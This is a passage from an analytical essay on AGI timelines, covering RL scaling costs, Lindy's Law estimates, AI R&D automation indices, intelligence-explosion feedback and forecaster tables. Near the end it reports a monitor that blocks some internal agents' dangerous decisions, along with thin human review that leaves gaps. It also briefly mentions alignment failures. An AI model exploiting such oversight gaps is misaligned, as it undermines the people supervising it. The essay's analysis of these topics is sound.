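Developers could afford the early increases in reinforcement learning because they began with so little. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the cost of pretraining, a 5.5-fold increase. Ord believed that xAI had reached this point with Grok 4 in July 2025 and that its competitors were close. He calculated that to gain the equivalent of one more GPT generation, xAI would have to replace every chip in its data centre with five data centres and use five years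 of the world's electricity.

He concluded that cheap growth in reinforcement learning was nearly over. In October 2025 he allowed for one more jump in reasoning ability, and in the November version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he allowed for "another jump or two". The best score on Epoch's index then rose by about 12 points in the eight months to June 2026, somewhat faster than its usual trend. These may have been the jumps he allowed for, and developers can also improve pretraining or have models reason for longer, so the rise doesn't refute him, but it shows that his argument can't be used to predict when progress will end.

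His estimate also assumes that the methods stay the same. It rests on one company's charts, mostly for mathematics, and a better training procedure or pretrained model could get more from the same amount of reinforcement learning. The consequence he draws for cost would be harder to avoid. If most future gains come from longer reasoning, users pay for them every time they use the model. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of general AI allows a system to cost at most five times as much as a person. If an hour of professional work costs $60 and a model does it for $10 of computation, the model can use 30 times as much computation before it exceeds the $300 limit. That is less than the hundredfold increase that took o1 from 20% to 80%.

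### Broad training instead of efficient learning

Defenders of scaling can accept all of this and still argue that a model that learns inefficiently can be worth training, because it has to learn each skill only once, while every person has to learn it from scratch. If a model needs 1,000 times as much practice as a person to learn bookkeeping, and a million copies then do the work, the practice per copy is a thousandth of what a human bookkeeper needs.

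Broad training may also leave a model with less to learn on a new task, as it did for Goddard and colleagues' small transformers. A model that has worked through thousands of different accounting systems may need only a few minutes with the next one. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, told an audience in May 2026 that he would probably have called today's models general AI if he had seen them seven years earlier, according to The Decoder. He also said they still cannot learn from experience or make real breakthroughs.

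Patel agrees that it makes sense to train a model once in widely shared skills, but not in local ones like those of the biologist in his example. For some skills, the practice material doesn't exist. Nobody has recorded thousands of confidential negotiations, and a department that opened last week has no history of handling complaints to record. Research is the extreme case because it aims to find out what nobody knows yet.

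### How soon a new paradigm might come

Perhaps no amount of scaling will remove the limits, and general AI will need a different kind of system. Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes often about AI, argued in May 2026 that this would still not put general AI far off. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he lists the discoveries that led to today's models:

- neural networks in the 1950s;
- the multi-layer perceptron, a network with several layers of units, in 1967;
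- modern deep learning in 2010;
- the transformer in 2017;
- chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022;
- models that reason at length before answering in 2024.

Critics such as LeCun and Marcus usually think the field went wrong with the transformer, so general AI might need a discovery about as important as that one. Alexander estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb according to which something that has lasted for *a* years will probably last about as long again. As a formula,

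chance of waiting more than *t* further years = *a* / (*a* + *t*)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the formula gives even odds of a comparable discovery within nine years. It gives a 25% chance within three years, because the chance of no such discovery in that time is 9/(9 + 3), or 75%. For a discovery as important as deep learning, which was 16 years old, it gives a 25% chance within about five years. Alexander points out that people who think language models will be enough expect general AI in about the same time. He also expects faster progress than the formula implies, because the number of researchers is growing and AI will increasingly help them.

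Alexander's 25% estimate doesn't depend much on Lindy's Law. If major discoveries arrive at random at a constant average rate, four in the 70 years since the mid-1950s means one every 17.5 years and a 16% chance of another within three years. Counting only the two since 2010 gives one every eight years and a 31% chance.

However, someone applying the rule in 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, would have given even odds that the next major discovery would come by 1985. On Alexander's list, it came in 2010. The rule gives a 21% chance of waiting at least that long, and today it gives a 25% chance that the next discovery comparable to the transformer is more than 27 years away. The list also depends on hindsight, and anyone drawing one up has many choices about what to include. Alexander's list leaves out backpropagation, the method for calculating how to change each weight,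 which researchers popularised in 1986 and still use to train nearly every network. Including it would shorten the long gap.

A larger problem is that we can't tell what the next important discovery will do from how often such discoveries have happened. It might make models much cheaper to run but leave them unable to keep what they learn. If half of all discoveries of this size would remove the relevant limit, Alexander's 25% chance of success within three years falls to about 12%. But researchers can aim at a known problem, and many are working on this one. Someone may already have made the discovery. Few people knew in 2017 that the transformer would lead to ChatGPT, and something like Google's Hope could turn out to be the transformer's successor.

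A discovery takes time to have an effect. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander thinks most of that time went into building bigger models, and that companies could now use their existing computing power to train a new design immediately. He also expects them to have several candidates ready if language models stop improving, so that progress would resume where it had stopped. Companies could reuse their chips for a new design, but they might have to replace the training data, methods and engineering experience they developed around transformers. His argument is strongest against people who are sure that general AI is far away because language models have a flaw. A 25% chance of an early breakthrough is a good reason not to be sure, though such a breakthrough is still less likely than not.

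### How much AI research models already do

Alexander's expectation of faster progress depends partly on AI systems that do research. In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on this in its R&D Automation Index, which uses Epoch AI's scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, the model "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" by completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, and none was at AL5.

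*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic arrived at these numbers. Anthropic extracted about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and internal messages and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how people and models carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. The result would be too high if Claude overestimated what models contribute, or if internal messages mentioned an agent's successes more often than the repairs someone made afterwards. A constant bias of this sort could affect the 26% figure without explaining the rise from under 1%, but outside raters would need to check both the figure and the rise.

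*Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary, Bloomberg) called the figure the clearest indication yet that AI can speed up the development of future models. But the share of work that a model leads is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. Suppose the percentages are shares of working time. If the 26% that Claude leads took no time and nothing else changed, the other 74% would remain, and research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If Claude's help also halved the time for the 64% of work where it collaborates, the total time would fall to 42% of the original, and research would go 2.4 times as fast. Anthropic's index is compatible with either result. Experiments may also have to wait for chips, however quickly someone writes the code. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

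OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built what it calls an automated research intern. By its definition, the system works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI estimated that the success rate for tasks of that length was 35% in October. If the same proportion needed help then, the system completed fewer than 18% of them alone. A real intern might not do better on tasks chosen for an AI, but the word "intern" suggests more independence than these figures show.

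Models have improved quickly at parts of research that others can check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, in which a model receives the code and data of a published paper and must reproduce the results. Success rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an internal experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic has also described an experiment in which automated researchers mitigated ten alignment failures, cases where a model behaves in ways its developers don't want. This result is encouraging for work on known faults, since a test that exposes a fault can also show whether a remedy works. It is weaker evidence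 about whether automated researchers could find a new way for models to learn.

Results on open-ended research are worse. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended similarly. Two cases are very few, though. NeurIPS accepts only about a quarter of submissions, and a researcher with that success rate would fail twice in a row 56% of the time. The original authors may also have been unusually hard to satisfy because they already had their own answers. Still, the study shows a large gap between doing the engineering for a research project and producing a result that experts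 accept.

Outsiders can't resolve much of this with the available data. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that benchmarks may not reflect how much research companies have automated. They propose other measures, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of wages. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concludes in *When AI Builds AI* that the evidence is insufficient to measure or forecast automated research. Almost all of that evidence comes from what companies decide to release.

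### When faster research speeds itself up

AI systems that help build better AI systems create a feedback loop. Ord, who has studied the mathematics of such loops, writes that under certain conditions one might produce an "intelligence explosion", a rapid escalation of AI capabilities. The outcome depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose one major improvement takes 12 months and makes all later research 20% faster. If the next improvement requires 10% more work, it takes 12 × 1.1/1.2 = 11 months, and progress accelerates. If it requires 30% more work, it takes 13 months, and progress slows despite the better tools.

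Nobody knows which case describes AI research. A steady rise on Epoch's index could mean that AI is contributing a lot, but only just enough to offset harder problems, or that it is contributing little and the problems have not become much harder. CSET thinks an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

### Whether models can supply what they lack

The hope that models will do the research needed to remove the two limits seems circular. Researchers learn from months of failed experiments, and one wrong assumption can spoil all the work built on it. If models can't learn on the job and aren't reliable, they seem unfit to discover how to overcome those limits.

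Models that lack continual learning could still help discover it, because a process can produce an ability it doesn't have. Evolution produced brains that learn within a lifetime, although genes don't. AI companies also combine models with people, who can remember why an earlier experiment failed and notice when a result looks wrong. A model that does a quarter of the work can therefore speed up the discovery. The lack of continual learning matters more for the stronger claim that AI systems will soon do research alone.

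How much unreliable models can achieve depends mainly on how well their answers are checked. Suppose an agent solves a hard problem in 5% of its attempts, and a program accepts every correct solution and rejects every wrong one. In 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. The user receives only correct solutions, even though the agent is no more reliable than before. Now suppose the program also accepts 1 in 20 wrong answers. On average, 100 attempts produce 5 correct answers and 95 wrong ones, and the program accepts nearly 5 of the wrong ones. About half of the answers the user receives are then wrong, and later work may depend on those errors.

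Models have had their greatest research successes in mathematics, where the checks are best. In *AI #196* (26 November 2026), Mowshowitz reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It was originally 17.4 million lines long, and Anthropic used Claude to reduce it to 76,000. At ten tokens a line, the original would fill more than 170 context windows of a million tokens, so no model could have read it all at once. Lean makes this manageable because anyone can reuse a checked result without rereading its proof. A growing collection of verified results seems to have done much of what lasting memory does for a human mathematician. Mowshowitz doesn't say how much of the thinking was Alpoge's. A person must also confirm that the statement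 in Lean matches the Riemann hypothesis, because the computer can't check that.

If the proof holds up, it is hard to argue that a model with fixed weights can contribute nothing new. But that wouldn't show that such a model could do biology or run a company. A false step in a Lean proof shows up within seconds or minutes, whereas a drug may take years to fail. In much AI research, the time it takes to find an error is somewhere in between. A faster way to run a model is easy to test, because the developer can time it and compare the answers.

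Researchers can also test robustness quickly, at least against harmless changes. A program can reword thousands of tasks and measure whether a new training method reduces the resulting loss in performance. But in Go, defences that stopped the known attacks failed against newly trained ones. Machines can search for new attacks too, though, and this kind of research should suit automated researchers fairly well.

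Continual learning is harder to check. A benchmark run with a few dozen related tasks takes little time and money, and automated researchers could use it to compare hundreds of methods. But employers care whether a model still improves after six months without losing its earlier abilities. Developers could speed up a simulated job, but they would have to build one that contains the right things to learn. In 2026, models designed tests for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Models have therefore recently done badly at deciding what to measure, which is the part of the problem that most needs good judgment. If automated researchers improved scores on a bad benchmark, people might discover the mistake only after months of use.

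Checking also becomes harder as the number of agents grows. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any given time in August 2026. A monitor that looks for dangerous behaviour examined more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000. People reviewed only about 50 of the most worrying records a week, which is too few to find out how many of the agents' scientific conclusions are wrong.

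### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of general AI differ by decades, partly because forecasters define it differently. The table lists several of these forecasts alongside two predictions about learning on the job from the debate over Patel's essay.

| Who, and when | What they forecast | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2025 | AI that learns flexibly on the job | End of 2028 |
| Patel, June 2025 | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | 2032 |
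| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute's definition | 2047 |
| Experts, April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute's definition | 2050 |

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts, and between 1,800 and 1,900 people had answered each of these questions. To count as weakly general AI, a system must pass a version of the Turing test, do well on two tests of language and school mathematics, and learn an old Atari game from less than 100 hours of play. The first general AI system must pass a harder Turing test, score highly in many academic subjects and in programming, and control a robot that assembles a model car. Trouble with robot hands could therefore delay the 2032 date, and such a delay would not be evidence about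 learning or robustness in office work.

The institute's definition excludes physical work but requires much more in other work. The institute's dates also assume that general AI arrives before 2100, and the experts' median estimate was an 80% chance that people will generally agree by then that it exists. If half of that 80% falls before 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is only about 40%.

AI Futures, the group behind *AI 2027*, relies more on trends. In April 2026 it put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, a 16-hour horizon would reach 167 hours, or one working month, in 14 or 15 months, in the summer of 2027. A horizon of that length wouldn't by itself give models the ability Kokotajlo expects by the end of 2028. Hassabis said in May 2026 that general AI was possible within five years, which is compatible with nearly every row of the table.

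Forecasters have made large mistakes in both directions. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. More recent forecasts have mostly erred by being too cautious. The Metaculus date for weakly general AI became more than a decade earlier during 2022, and the Forecasting Research Institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. That is a reason to move the institute's dates earlier, but perhaps not by much, because its definition is about work. The experts' known errors are about benchmarks, where scores have risen faster than the share of real work that models complete.
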